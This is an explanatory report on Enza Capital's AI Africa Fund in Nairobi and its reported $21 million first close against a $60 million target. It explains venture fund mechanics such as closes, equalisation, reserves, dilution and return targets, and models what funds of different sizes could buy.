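# Enza Capital's AI Africa Fund and its $21 million first close

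## What was announced, and who Enza Capital is

Enza Capital, an investment firm in Nairobi, launched the AI Africa Fund in November 2026. It is a venture capital fund, which buys shares in young private companies, and it will back AI startups and AI-enabled businesses (those that use AI to deliver other products or services) across Africa. The fund has reached a first close of about $21 million, which means that a first group of investors has promised that much and the fund can begin to operate. This is about 35% of Enza's $60 million target. The hard cap, the most the fund may accept under its own terms, is $80 million.

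### The announcements

Enza Capital wrote on its *Careers* page in September 2026 that it was "in the advanced stages of launching" the AI Africa Fund, and advertised for two investors to work on both the new fund and its older ones.

The news site iAfrica reported the launch on 6 November. Whitehead (2026), in *Enza Capital Launches Dedicated AI Africa Fund*, wrote that the fund will not back frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which are very expensive to train. Whitehead (2026) reported the figures six days later, on 12 November, in *Enza Capital Reaches $21m First Close for AI Africa Fund*. The gap between the reports does not show how long Enza took to raise the $21 million. LoftyInc Capital, another African venture firm, began raising its latest fund in 2023 and held its first close only in 2025, according to *Loftyinc Capital Closes Its $60 Million Alpha Fund*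 (2026).

All three figures come from one journalist at iAfrica. No press release from Enza, regulatory filing or report in a second outlet has surfaced to confirm them. The recruitment page confirms the fund's name and that Enza was about to launch it, but gives no sum. There is no particular reason to doubt iAfrica, since details like a target and a hard cap usually come from the firm itself or from someone it has pitched to. Still, the numbers are best treated as reported, and "about $21 million" as rounded.

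As far as public sources show, Enza has not named any investor in the first close or disclosed the fund's life (the number of years before it must sell its holdings and return the money), the size of the cheques it will write, or the fees it will charge. LoftyInc, for example, disclosed more when it closed its Alpha Fund at $60 million on 1 December 2026. It said it had 38 investors, would write cheques averaging around $1 million, and would hold back 40% of the money for companies already in the portfolio. The comparison is slightly unfair to Enza, because LoftyInc was announcing the end of its fundraising and Enza is near the start.

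Enza Capital is a different firm from enza, an Abu Dhabi payments company. Wamda's *enza attracts $6 million investment to expand its African payments network* (2026) reported the payments company's $6 million round on 9 November.

### How a venture fund works

The investors in a venture fund are called limited partners. The general partner, here Enza Capital, manages the fund and chooses which companies to invest in. Each limited partner promises a sum, called its commitment, and pays it over several years as the general partner asks for it.

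Limited partners are mostly institutions and rich families. According to allAfrica (2026), LoftyInc's limited partners include pension funds, sovereign-backed investors, family offices (firms that manage one family's wealth) and development finance institutions. Development finance institutions are publicly backed investors with a mandate to finance private business in poorer countries.

A general partner earns money in two ways. It takes a management fee every year to pay for salaries, travel and lawyers, whether or not the investments do well. It also takes carried interest, or "carry", a share of the fund's profit that is customarily around 20%. Carry depends on exits, which turn an investment into cash by selling shares through an acquisition, stock market listing or private resale. Until then, the fund may own shares that look valuable on paper but have nothing to pay out.

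Startups raise money in a sequence of named rounds. Pre-seed money goes to founders who may have little more than an idea and a prototype. A seed round pays for building a working product and finding the first customers. By Series A, the company should have some evidence that people will pay for its product, and it raises money to sell to many more of them. Series B typically pays for expansion, for instance into new countries. No regulator enforces these labels, so investors can disagree about whether a round is a large seed or a small Series A.

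African companies seem to get stuck between seed and Series A. Idris Ayodeji Bello, LoftyInc's managing partner, calls this a "graduation gap" and has built the Alpha Fund around it.

In each round the company issues new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller percentage of it. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a company, and in a later round new investors buy shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. The fund now owns 16%. To stay at 20%, it has to buy some of the new shares itself. Investors call this a follow-on investment, and the money a fund sets aside for this is its reserves.

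### Enza's founders and earlier funds

Mike Mompi, John Lazar and David Cohen started Enza in 2019. Mompi, the managing partner, had worked as a venture and public markets investor, according to Kauffman Fellows' *Mike Mompi*. In Disrupt Africa's *Meet the Investor* (2021), Mompi traced the decision to invest in Africa to a first angel investment (a stake bought with one's own money) in a Ghanaian business. Mompi then worked at the Global Innovation Fund in London before moving to Nairobi to set up the firm.

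Lazar is general partner and chairs the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a computing education charity. He is a fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering, which says he sits on the boards of four of Enza's companies. Cohen spent about six years at Goldman Sachs and about twenty as a partner at the investment firm Farallon Capital. According to One Acre Fund's *David I. Cohen*, he now runs a family-office investment fund and a charitable trust for Africa.

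In an early profile on VC4A, a website for African startups and their investors, Enza described itself as a "patient investment vehicle" with a handful of supporters, making seed investments of up to $1 million in sub-Saharan Africa. By September 2023 it had made 48 investments in 31 companies, as reported in TechCabal's *Enza Capital launches $58 million Founder partner program in Africa* (2023). Seventeen of those investments, more than a third, were therefore in companies it had already backed. The portfolio has since grown to over 40 companies, according to Africa Tech Summit's *Mike Mompi*, a speaker biography written six years after the firm started.

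In May 2026, before the AI fund's launch, Enza Capital's website described its general approach and covered only its older vehicles. Enza invested at any stage from pre-seed to Series B, with a first cheque of between $250,000 and $5 million, most often between $500,000 and $2 million. It preferred to lead or co-lead a round, which meant helping to set the terms. Founders received the money about two and a half months after their first call, on average. The AI Africa Fund may well work in the same way, but Enza has not said so, and the cheque sizes in particular may differ.

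At that point the firm had three pools of money:

| Vehicle | Type | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Fund I | Early-stage fund, closed to new investors | Backed 23 companies, 12 of which received at least one follow-on investment |
| Fund II | Early-stage fund, closed to new investors | Closed in 2023, size disputed |
| Enza Growth Capital | Evergreen vehicle for later-stage investment | Up to $20 million per company, for companies already in Enza's portfolio |

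The database company Preqin lists the same three vehicles: two closed early-stage funds and one evergreen vehicle. The evergreen vehicle has no fixed end date, so it can hold shares for longer than an ordinary fund, which must eventually sell even if the timing is bad. No public source gives the amount of money in Growth Capital. A single $20 million investment would equal more than a third of all the money Enza announced in 2023, so that figure is probably an upper limit rather than a typical investment.

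Enza added AI to its stated interests fairly recently. Reports from 2023 list its sectors as fintech, logistics, health, human capital and climate. By May 2026, Enza had added AI and cybersecurity to the list on its website. Some of its earlier portfolio companies already used AI. The 2023 portfolio included EarthAcre, a Nairobi firm that models ecosystems with machine learning, and Cloudline, a Cape Town maker of autonomous cargo airships, according to ImpactAlpha's *With $58 million for African startups, Enza Capital will share profits*.

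In May 2026, Enza listed offices in Nairobi, Johannesburg, London and New York. *Enza Capital Secures $58 Million to Deepen Focus on African Tech Startups* (Aimuengheuwa, 2023) reported that the firm also planned to open offices in Lagos and a French-speaking African city, but neither was on the 2026 list. Enza looks for investments in ten countries, including Nigeria, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire, so it has presumably been covering those three from elsewhere.

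### The $58 million of 2023

Enza's last big announcement before the AI fund came in September 2023, and journalists disagreed about whether the $58 million it had raised was for one fund or two. Disrupt Africa (2023) reported the close of a "US$58 million Fund II", and ImpactAlpha also wrote that Enza had raised $58 million for its second fund. TechCabal, Aimuengheuwa and Condia's *Enza Capital secures $58 million to back African tech startups* reported that the sum was spread across two funds. Megwai (2023), in *Enza Capital Secures $58 Million Investment, Launches Founder Partner Program*, reported the same and attributed the claim to the firm.

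WeeTracker's wording probably explains the confusion. It reported that Enza was closing Fund II, "increasing AUM to USD 58 M". AUM, or assets under management, is all the money a firm manages. If closing Fund II increased the total to $58 million, Enza already managed some of that money, so Fund II must be smaller than $58 million. WeeTracker's text reads like a press release, and it contains a long quotation from Mompi that also appears word for word in Disrupt Africa's report. A journalist in a hurry could easily turn "the close of Fund II, increasing AUM to $58 million" into "a $58 million Fund II", and the opposite mistake seems less likely.

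So $58 million was most likely the total across Enza's funds. Nobody has published the split, so the size of Fund II is unknown. It also isn't certain that the total excluded Growth Capital.

If the $58 million was Fund II alone, a $60 million AI Africa Fund would be an unremarkable next step, about the same size as its predecessor. If it was everything Enza had under management in 2023, the firm is now trying to raise more than that for AI alone, and nearly 40% more at the hard cap.

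Enza's earlier funds raised money from private individuals, family offices, foundations, hedge funds, other venture firms and funds of funds (which invest in other funds, not directly in companies), according to Condia and Aimuengheuwa. Neither lists any development finance institutions as investors, though LoftyInc's Alpha Fund has seven. Enza has not disclosed whether any have invested in the AI Africa Fund.

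### The Founder Partner programme

Along with the $58 million, Enza announced that the founders and leadership teams of its portfolio companies would become co-owners of the firm. In practice this appears to mean a share of the carry. TechCabal reported that Enza had set aside 10% of its carry pool for founders. According to Condia, each founder's share depends on factors including the size of Enza's first cheque, any follow-on investments and the founder's referrals of other businesses.

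The 10% comes out of the general partner's carry pool, so it reduces what Enza's own team would earn and costs the limited partners nothing. Disrupt Africa quoted Lazar as saying that it aligns everyone from limited partners to management teams and makes success more likely for all of them. His argument has some merit. A founder normally has nearly all of their wealth in one company, which will probably fail. A small claim on thirty others is a kind of insurance, and it gives founders a reason to help each other with hiring or introductions.

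The sums are likely to be modest, though. If a hypothetical fund made a $50 million profit and paid the customary 20% carry (Enza's actual rate is not public), the carry would be $10 million and the founders' share $1 million. Divided equally among 31 companies, that is about $32,000 each, possibly a decade after the first investment. By comparison, a founder who still owns 30% of a company that sells for $20 million receives $6 million, so the programme is unlikely to change how hard founders work on their own businesses.

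Aimuengheuwa called the scheme "altruistic", which seems generous given that referrals count towards a founder's share. Founders hear about promising new companies before investors do, so it is sensible for Enza to pay them, in effect, for referrals. But a founder who recommends Enza to a friend may have a financial interest in doing so.

Enza has not said whether founders backed by the AI Africa Fund will join the programme or, if they do, whether they will share in carry from the new fund alone or from the older funds too.

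## How a fund raises money in stages

A venture fund rarely raises all its money at once. The manager can start investing after the first close but keeps fundraising until the final close, after which the fund accepts no new commitments. Enza needs $39 million more to reach its target, or $59 million more to reach its hard cap.

Enza has not published its contract with its limited partners, but most funds follow a similar pattern. The *Model Limited Partnership Agreement*, a public template from the Institutional Limited Partners Association (ILPA), is a good guide to that pattern. It is designed for buyout funds (which buy controlling stakes in companies) under Delaware law, and it presumably favours investors because ILPA represents them. Enza's contract could differ on any of the points below.

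### From marketing to first close

The manager first pitches the fund to possible investors. Some respond with a soft commitment, a non-binding verbal promise or letter of intent. Carta's *Fund closing* (2022), a guide from a company that sells software to fund managers, advises collecting these before the first close, because the time allowed for the rest of the fundraising starts then. It also suggests having the documents ready at least a month ahead, or up to three months if investors are likely to negotiate, so that their lawyers have time to review them.

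At a close, each investor signs and the general partner countersigns, which makes the investor's soft commitment binding. Under the template's terms, as summarised in ILPA (2020), the general partner chooses the closing date once commitments reach a minimum set in the contract. Enza's minimum, if it has one, is not public.

VC Lab (2023), a training programme for new fund managers, puts a typical first close at 10% to 25% of the total fund size, and Carta says some investors look for 20% of the target. Enza's $21 million exceeds both benchmarks, at 35% of its target and 26.25% of its hard cap. But these are rules of thumb for newer managers. Enza has already raised two early-stage funds and could go back to their investors, so a 35% first close is respectable but not remarkable.

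### What the manager can do after a first close

The manager can now make capital calls. The template requires the manager to give at least ten business days' notice and state how much will go to investments, expenses and fees. Each limited partner then pays its share. For example, if the AI Africa Fund called $4.2 million from its first-close investors, one that had committed $5 million would owe $1 million.

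The $21 million consists of commitments, so the fund may have no cash at all on the day of the first close. VC Lab says that most new managers call some capital immediately, but few have a reason to call all of it. Investors judge a fund partly by its internal rate of return, a yearly rate that depends on how long the fund has had their money, and idle cash lowers that rate.

A first investment wouldn't prove that the limited partners had paid in, because a fund can borrow while it waits for a capital call. Under ILPA's template, it can borrow up to 15% of commitments for up to six months. For a $21 million fund, that is $3.15 million, enough for one or two investments.

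The promises are still fairly reliable, because breaking one is expensive. Under ILPA's (2019) full template, a limited partner who misses a payment gets a warning and five business days to pay. After that, the manager can charge 10% interest, sell the partner's stake at half price or less, or cancel the stake. These figures are only suggestions for the parties to negotiate, but a contract with no penalty at all would be unusual.

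The manager can also start charging its management fee at the first close. Mayer Brown's *Analysis of the ILPA Model Fund Agreement* (2020) explains that the template starts the fee at the fund's first investment, but that the first close may be a better starting date for some funds. Investors would rather not pay fees before the fund has invested in anything, but the manager has salaries to pay in the meantime.

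Publicity is another good reason to close early. Private Funds CFO's *How to handle a challenging LPA negotiation* notes that managers value a strong first close for the signal it sends to other investors.

A drawback of closing early is that the fund's time limits start before fundraising ends. In the template, the fund's life, usually ten years, and its period for making new investments, usually five, both run from the first close. A manager who spends 18 months raising the rest of the money goes through almost a third of the investment period without knowing the fund's final size.

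### How late investors catch up

Someone who joins a year after the first close buys into a fund that already owns shares in companies. Funds usually handle this through equalisation, which treats late investors as if they had joined on the first day.

This example uses Enza's reported totals but an invented capital call. The fund calls $4.2 million from its first-close investors, which is 20% of the $21 million they committed, and spends all of it on shares in startups. A year later it admits new investors with commitments of $39 million and reaches its $60 million target. If all the investors had joined at the start, the $4.2 million would have been 7% of their total commitments. The new investors therefore pay in 7% of $39 million, or $2.73 million, which the fund passes on to the early investors.

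| | First-close investors | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $21 million | $39 million |
| Paid in before equalisation | $4.2 million (20%) | $0 |
| Equalisation payment | Receive $2.73 million | Pay $2.73 million |
| Paid in after equalisation | $1.47 million (7%) | $2.73 million (7%) |
| Interest at 8% for one year | Receive about $218,000 | Pay about $218,000 |

The newcomers pay interest because the early investors have in effect lent them $2.73 million for a year. This interest does not count towards the newcomers' commitments. When the early investors get the $2.73 million back, the manager adds it to what they still owe and can call it again, so they can't treat it as a profit. An early investor with a $5 million commitment would get back $650,000 of the $1 million it had paid, plus $52,000 in interest.

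The template's suggested rate of 8% is negotiable. Preqin (2025) found that limited partners had won more favorable terms, including on late-close interest rates. ILPA (2019) also recommends, in principles published alongside its template, that the interest go to the first-close investors and not to the fund.

A real capital call would probably include some management fee, which works differently. Newcomers owe the fee from the date it started, and under the template they pay it to the manager without interest. At 2% a year, newcomers with $39 million of commitments would owe the manager $780,000 for the year they missed. The 2% is also an assumption, but Proskauer's *Fundraising Terms and Trends in North American Buyout Funds* (2026) found that rate in 63% of the funds in its sample.

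### Why some investors wait

Equalisation is based on what the fund paid for its shares, not on their current value. In the example, the newcomers get 65% of a portfolio that cost $4.2 million. If one of the startups has done very well and the portfolio is now worth $8.4 million, the newcomers have paid about $2.95 million, including interest, for a stake worth $5.46 million. If the portfolio has instead fallen to half its cost, their stake is worth less than $1.4 million, but they could have looked at the portfolio and decided not to invest.

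So an investor who waits can see some of the companies before deciding, and pays 8% a year on a small part of its commitment to do so. That seems cheap, since investors at a first close have to commit money before they know what the fund will buy, which the industry calls blind-pool risk. But Townsend's *Risk and Opportunity in Late-Stage Fundraises* (2025) points out that late investors may start "in a hole" if the portfolio hasn't grown fast enough to cover the interest and fees they owe. This is a real possibility for a venture fund, because a one-year-old startup often has no new share price.

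The other reason to wait is the fund's size. Carta says that limited partners generally don't want to hold more than 10% to 15% of a fund. Whether a $5 million commitment is too large by this standard depends on how much everyone else puts in:

| Final size of the fund | Still to raise | Share held by a $5 million investor |
|---|---|---|
| $21 million (first close) | $0 | 23.8% |
| $60 million (target) | $39 million | 8.3% |
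| $80 million (hard cap) | $59 million | 6.25% |

An institution that can hold no more than 10% of any fund could put up to $2.1 million into a $21 million fund, or $6 million into a $60 million one. If it commits $5 million at the first close, it is betting that others will invest later. If every institution waits to avoid that risk, nobody commits first, which is perhaps why managers often turn to people who already know them.

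Managers can also offer early investors a discount on fees. In Troutman's *The Fee Table Has Turned* (2026), a discussion among lawyers who set up funds, one lawyer said these discounts are becoming more common for investors who join at or near the first close. The savings are not huge. A hypothetical cut of a quarter of a percentage point in the yearly fee would save a $5 million investor $12,500 a year. According to Private Funds CFO, managers who offer these discounts to build momentum often find it hard to refuse them to later investors. If everyone gets the discount, investors have less reason to commit early.

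Preqin's *Private Capital Fund Terms Advisor 2026 Part 1* (2026) reports that weaker fundraising has shifted bargaining power towards limited partners, so they are in a good position to ask for a discount. Enza has not said whether its first-close investors got one.

### Later closes, the final close and the hard cap

ILPA's template sets the final close 12 months after the first. Carta also says 12 months is typical, with a possible extension of six or 12 months if enough limited partners agree. VC Lab expects two or three further closes over 12 to 18 months. If Enza's first close came shortly before iAfrica reported it, and Enza has the usual 12 months, the final close would come by about November 2027. A six- or 12-month extension could move it to May or November 2028.

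Funds commonly hold interim closes between the first and the final one. AHL Venture Partners, for instance, held the first close of an African credit fund in May 2026 and later a second, which brought the fund to $45.5 million of its $70 million target. Each extra close shows progress to investors who are still hesitating, but it also requires another round of equalisation.

A first close doesn't show that a fund will reach its target. Enza still has to raise nearly twice as much as it has raised so far, and presumably the most willing investors have already signed. Venture funds in general are also finding it harder to raise money. According to Carta's *In a slow fundraising environment, investors spy an opportunity for emerging managers*, the number of new venture funds fell by 41% in 2025 and the cash they raised by 37%, mainly because investors have had few exits. In the United States,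 PitchBook and NVCA's *Q1 2026 PitchBook NVCA Venture Monitor* found that five firms raised 73.1% of the money committed to venture funds in the first quarter of 2026. Neither source is about Africa in particular, but some of the investors Enza might approach also invest in American and European funds.

Connect Money reported that private funds of all kinds took a median of 11.5 months to close in early 2026, the shortest in a decade. But this only counts funds that closed, and when fewer managers succeed, those who do may be the ones investors were keen on from the start.

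A fund can finish above or below its target, but the hard cap is binding. It protects limited partners from a manager who would otherwise raise too much. At a 2% fee, every extra $10 million brings in $200,000 a year, so the manager has a reason to accept more money than it can invest well. A fund for young startups that raised far too much would have to write bigger cheques, move to older companies, or back more startups than its staff can look after. Under ILPA's template, parallel funds also count towards the cap, so a manager can't use one to get around it.

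Enza's cap is a third above its target. If investors offered the fund $100 million, it would have to turn away $20 million.

Existing investors lose influence as a fund grows, although growth alone doesn't reduce the value of their stakes, because a smaller percentage of a bigger fund can be worth the same amount. Under the template, limited partners can dismiss a manager who has done nothing wrong only if those with 75% of the commitments agree. An investor who commits $5 million to a $21 million fund holds 23.8% of the commitments, almost enough to block a dismissal alone. In an $80 million fund, the same commitment is 6.25%, and the investor would need many allies to block one.

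### If the fund stops near $21 million

If Enza found hardly any more investors, the fund would still exist, and its limited partners would still owe the money they had promised. Carta says that investors sometimes pull out when a manager has to change its strategy, but that this is rare. A fund of roughly this size can be normal. First Circle Capital, which backs African fintech startups, aimed to raise $25 million for its first fund and closed it at $26 million in November 2026, according to allAfrica.

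First Circle planned for $25 million, whereas Enza is planning for $60 million. If Enza raised only the $21 million from its first close, about a third of its target, it would have to back fewer companies, write smaller cheques or keep smaller reserves. It has to make some of these decisions before it knows the fund's final size. For example, three investments of $2 million each in the first year would take up 10% of a $60 million fund but almost 29% of a $21 million one, and Enza could not easily undo them. Contracts also tend to cap a fund's investment in any one company at a percentage of commitments. A hypothetical 15% cap would be $9 million in the larger fund and $3.15 million in the smaller.

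At 2%, the fee would also shrink from $1.2 million a year to $420,000, while the yearly audit and much of the legal work would cost about the same. This could be a serious problem for a new firm, but Enza can probably spread some of its costs across its older funds.

A cautious manager can reduce the risk by making small investments until the later closes, but a promising startup may not wait a year for the rest of its money.

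## What $21 million, $60 million or $80 million can buy

The AI Africa Fund's terms are not public, so any estimate of what it can buy depends on assumptions. The table applies the same illustrative assumptions to all three sizes: the manager charges 2% of commitments a year for ten years, keeps half of the remaining money in reserves, and spends the other half on first cheques averaging $1 million.

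| | First close | Target | Hard cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | $21 million | $60 million | $80 million |
| Management fees over ten years | $4.2 million | $12 million | $16 million |
| Left to invest | $16.8 million | $48 million | $64 million |
| Reserves | $8.4 million | $24 million | $32 million |
| First cheques | $8.4 million | $24 million | $32 million |
| Companies, at $1 million each | 8 | 24 | 32 |

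Many managers reduce the fee once they stop making new investments, but this barely changes the result. If the fee fell to 1% after five years, a $60 million fund would save $3 million, enough to back one more company after half is set aside for reserves. Legal and audit costs, which aren't in the table, would use up some of that saving.

LoftyInc's Alpha Fund is a good check on these assumptions because it is about as big as Enza's target. The fund's 40% reserve comes to about $24 million, the same as in the table, and LoftyInc plans to back at least 20 companies by 2029, according to allAfrica. Oluwadara (2025) reported a plan for 20 to 25 companies when the fund held its first close, with follow-on investments of up to $5 million. So 24 companies is realistic for $60 million.

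### Larger and smaller cheques

The number of companies depends heavily on the average first cheque:

| Average first cheque | $21 million fund | $60 million fund | $80 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 16 companies | 48 companies | 64 companies |
| $1 million | 8 companies | 24 companies | 32 companies |
| $2 million | 4 companies | 12 companies | 16 companies |

The top and bottom rows show the limits of Enza Capital's usual first investment from its older vehicles. The full range for those vehicles is $250,000 to $5 million, and a $21 million fund could back 33 companies at the low end or one at the high end. These terms are not known to apply to the AI fund.

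Enza says it reserves "significant capital" for follow-on investments but gives no percentage. It made at least one follow-on investment in 12 of Fund I's 23 companies. If the AI fund made follow-on investments in half of its companies, it would have about $2 million in reserves for each of them at any of the three fund sizes. But the Fund I figure includes every follow-on, however small, so Enza's actual reserves could be well above or below half.

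A manager with more money may also write bigger cheques instead of backing more companies. The Nclude Fund, which invests mainly in Egypt, closed at over $112 million in October 2026. According to Wamda's *DPI Venture Capital closes Nclude Fund at over $112 million* (2026), it has invested in 15 companies since 2022, at $500,000 to $10 million per company. It has nearly twice LoftyInc's money and is still investing, but it may not end up with many more companies.

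### Why the number of companies matters

Most venture investments lose money, and a few winners produce most of the return. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) studied American startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for their investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money, but they produced about half of the total return. Many of the exit prices were estimates, though other reasonable estimates gave similar results.

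Investors' own records show a similar pattern. *VC Fund Returns Are More Skewed Than You Think* (Levine, 2020) cites data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures in which 65% of investment rounds returned less than was invested and 4% returned more than ten times the investment. Horsley Bridge, which has invested in hundreds of venture funds, found that about 6% of those funds' investments generated about 60% of the returns (Dixon, 2015, *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*). These figures are mostly American, and African returns may differ.

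If each company has a 4% chance of returning more than ten times the investment, independently of the others, a fund with 8 companies has a 28% chance of owning at least one such winner. The chance rises to 62% with 24 companies and 73% with 32. These are probably overestimates for an AI fund, because its companies share some risks. For example, a change in the price of the AI models they build on could hurt many of them at once.

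A smaller fund also needs fewer winners. A $1 million cheque that returns ten times brings in $10 million, which is almost half of a $21 million fund but only a sixth of a $60 million one. Investing in more companies makes the result depend less on luck, but it doesn't raise the average return.

*Venture Capital Portfolio Construction* (Farina, Arpaia and colleagues, 2023) tested this with simulations at the venture firm Moonfire. For each portfolio size, it simulated 100,000 funds, with returns drawn from a distribution based on past investments. The worst funds with 10 companies got back about 9% of their money, while the worst with 50 got back about 41%. But when the return on any one investment was capped at 50 times, the chance of doubling the fund peaked at about 40 companies. For a manager who chose worse than average, adding companies raised the risk of a loss.

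Good judgement helps less than one might hope. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful venture firm had given companies when the firm first invested. The correlation between these scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1. The firm had already rejected the companies it liked least, so its partners may have been good at spotting bad companies, even though they couldn't tell which of the rest would do best.

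### What the companies must be worth

Venture managers commonly say they aim to return three times their investors' money. For a $60 million fund, that is $180 million. Only $48 million of the fund goes into companies, so those investments have to return 3.75 times their cost. If the fund owns 10% of each company at exit, the companies must be worth $1.8 billion in total.

The limited partners first get back their $60 million, which leaves a profit of $120 million. The manager takes 20% of that, or $24 million, as carried interest. A tenth of the $24 million might go to founders if Enza extends its Founder Partner programme to this fund. The limited partners receive $156 million in all, or 2.6 times their money.

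| | $21 million fund | $60 million fund | $80 million fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the fund | $63 million | $180 million | $240 million |
| Total company value needed, at 10% ownership | $630 million | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Profit | $42 million | $120 million | $160 million |
| Carried interest at 20% | $8.4 million | $24 million | $32 million |
| Paid to limited partners | $54.6 million | $156 million | $208 million |
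| Multiple for limited partners | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

A "3x net" return gives investors three times their money after fees and carry. To reach that, the $60 million fund would have to bring in $210 million from companies worth $2.1 billion.

The value would probably be spread very unevenly across the 24 companies. If the American pattern that Kerr and colleagues found held here, one or two companies would produce half of the $180 million, and would have to be worth about $900 million together.

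Few funds do this well. Walker (2025), in *What Percent of VC Funds Hit the 3x Net Target*, looked at nearly 2,000 American funds of $1 million to $100 million and found that in every starting year, only a minority had reached three times net or were on track to. Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Fund Performance Analysis Reveals Industry Remains Top-Heavy* (2026) gives Carta's figures for funds that started in 2017. The median fund stood at 1.89 times investors' money, while a fund needed 2.53 times to be in the top quarter and 4.08 times to be in the top tenth. A result of 2.6 times would have put Enza's fund just inside the top quarter.

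Those multiples include estimated values for shares the funds still hold. Cash returns are much lower. According to Carta's *VC Fund Performance*, by early 2026 fewer than 20% of the funds from 2017 and 2018 had paid back as much as their investors had put in.

The annual return also depends on how long investors wait. If they paid everything in on the first day, getting back 2.6 times their money would be a return of about 10% a year over ten years, but only 6.6% over fifteen. Carta's *Most Venture Funds Will Underperform Public Markets* suggests that four times investors' money after fees might be a better target if funds take fifteen years to return capital.

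### Dilution

The assumption that the fund owns 10% at exit may be generous. Later funding rounds shrink its stake, so it has to start with much more.

Suppose the fund pays $1 million for 20% of a startup, which values the company at $5 million. The startup then raises three more rounds, each time issuing new shares that make up 20% of the enlarged total. If the fund doesn't invest again, its stake falls to 16%, then 12.8%, and then 10.24%. At an initial valuation of $10 million, the same cheque would have bought 10%, and the fund would have ended with about 5%. At that level of ownership, a $60 million fund would need its companies to be worth about $3.5 billion together.

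One of Enza's recent investments shows how small a stake $1 million can buy. StartupList Africa lists Enza as an investor in Satlyt, a Kenyan-founded company that makes software for AI computing on satellites. Satlyt raised an $8 million seed round around the start of October 2026. If it sold a 20% stake in that round, which is a guess, $1 million would have bought 2.5%.

So the price of the first investment matters a lot. In CFA Institute's *Three Levers That Drive VC Returns* (2026), Scott Shane, a professor who also runs a small venture fund, argues that investors should spend less effort looking for rare, huge successes and more on negotiating prices and avoiding obvious failures. A lower price gives the fund a larger stake in every company for the same money, including the winners. If prices were 10% lower, Enza could buy stakes about 11% larger, and the value its companies needed would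 fall from $1.8 billion to $1.62 billion.

Shane's advice on avoiding failures is harder to reconcile with Horsley Bridge's records. Dixon found that the best funds lost money on more of their investments than the good funds. The best funds' big winners returned almost 70 times the investment on average, compared with around 20 times for the good funds. A manager who rejects everything that looks likely to fail may also reject some of those winners.

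The fund can use its reserves to limit dilution, but later shares usually cost more. In this example, the company raises $5 million, $15 million and $40 million in later rounds, and the fund buys a fifth of each round to keep its 20% stake. The company then sells for $500 million.

| Investment | Company's value after the round | Cost to the fund | Stake at exit | Proceeds | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
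| First cheque | $5 million | $1 million | 10.24% | $51.2 million | 51 |
| First follow-on | $25 million | $1 million | 2.56% | $12.8 million | 13 |
| Second follow-on | $75 million | $3 million | 3.2% | $16 million | 5.3 |
| Third follow-on | $200 million | $8 million | 4% | $20 million | 2.5 |

The last $8 million returns only 2.5 times its value, less than the 3.75 times the fund needs on average. The fund would have done better to invest that money in other companies, unless they were much more likely to fail.

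Farina and colleagues found a similar problem in their simulations. Funds that kept half their money for follow-ons and paid three times as much for the later shares were much more likely to lose money and less likely to earn high returns. They recommend keeping reserves as small as possible. But their basic simulation assumes that the manager makes a follow-on investment in every company. In a more selective version, the manager still puts more money into 70% of the companies that go on to lose money or only break even, and a manager who had learned anything useful since the first cheque should choose better.

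Kerr and colleagues explain why waiting for information can be valuable. They imagine a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. A test can identify the one project in ten that has a 10% chance of success. A project that passes is worth $890 on average after costs, so it makes sense to pay up to $89 for the test. A venture fund's first cheque works like that test, and its reserves let it invest more in the companies that pass.

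This suggests that a fund should use its reserves early, when a company has shown some promise but its shares are still fairly cheap.

### Whether a small fund is at a disadvantage

Most new venture funds in Carta's data are smaller than $25 million. The usual argument for small funds is that one decent exit can repay the whole fund. If a company sells for $200 million and the fund owns 10%, the fund gets $20 million. This nearly covers $21 million of commitments, but only a third of $60 million or a quarter of $80 million.

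The argument is only partly right, because the small fund also has fewer chances of such an exit. To return three times their commitments, funds of all three sizes need their companies to be worth an average of about $75 million, counting complete failures as zero.

A small fund has an advantage if good companies are scarce. The AI Africa Fund would need about 24 companies at its target and about 32 at its hard cap. Enza backed 23 companies from Fund I, so it has experience with a portfolio of about this size, but it could choose those companies from many industries. If Enza can't find enough good AI businesses for a larger fund, it might pay higher prices or lower its standards.

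The main argument against small funds is that they can't keep investing in their most successful companies. Under the hypothetical 15% cap on any one company, a $21 million fund could invest only $3.15 million in the example startup. It could buy its full share of the first follow-on round, about a third of its share of the second, and none of the third. It would own 14% at exit, compared with 18% for a $60 million fund under the same cap.

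The small fund's investors can still do well. At a sale price of $500 million, its 14% stake would be worth $70 million, more than three times the $21 million they committed. The larger fund's 18% stake would be worth $90 million, or one and a half times its $60 million.

The company may suffer more than the fund. Farina and colleagues point out that other investors can take it as a bad sign when an existing investor doesn't join the next round. If African startups do struggle to get from seed to Series A, some will need money from their existing investors to survive until a new one invests, and a fund with no reserves left could lose a good company.

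Enza Growth Capital might fill the gap, since it makes later investments in Enza's portfolio companies. Enza has not said whether companies backed by the AI fund will qualify. If they do, any profit on those later investments would go to Growth Capital's investors, and the AI fund's stake would still be diluted. Enza would also manage both the buyer of the new shares and an existing shareholder, so it would need a fair way to set the price.

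Prof G Media argues that funds with more capital are less likely to go out of business while they wait years for exits. That risk is probably lower for Enza than for a firm with only one small fund.

LoftyInc raised $14 million for the predecessor to its $60 million Alpha Fund, and has now chosen to back fewer companies, write bigger cheques and take larger stakes, according to *Loftyinc Capital Closes Its $60 Million Alpha Fund*. This is some evidence in favour of larger funds, though managers also have reason to prefer them for the higher fees.

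On these assumptions, growing from $21 million to $60 million would help Enza much more than growing from $60 million to $80 million. Eight companies is a very small portfolio when most will probably lose money, while going from 24 to 32 makes only a modest difference. If the fund stayed at $21 million, Enza could write $500,000 cheques to about 16 companies, which would raise its chance of owning at least one tenfold winner from 28% to 48%. But it would own less of each company and might have to let other investors lead rounds it would prefer to lead.

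## What the fund will and will not back

According to Whitehead, the AI Africa Fund will back AI startups and AI-enabled businesses across Africa, but not frontier models. Enza Capital has not published the fund's mandate in its own words. On a version of its website that predates the fund, the firm says it generally looks for large problems in Africa that a company can solve commercially and "where technology is core". The new fund probably applies the same test.

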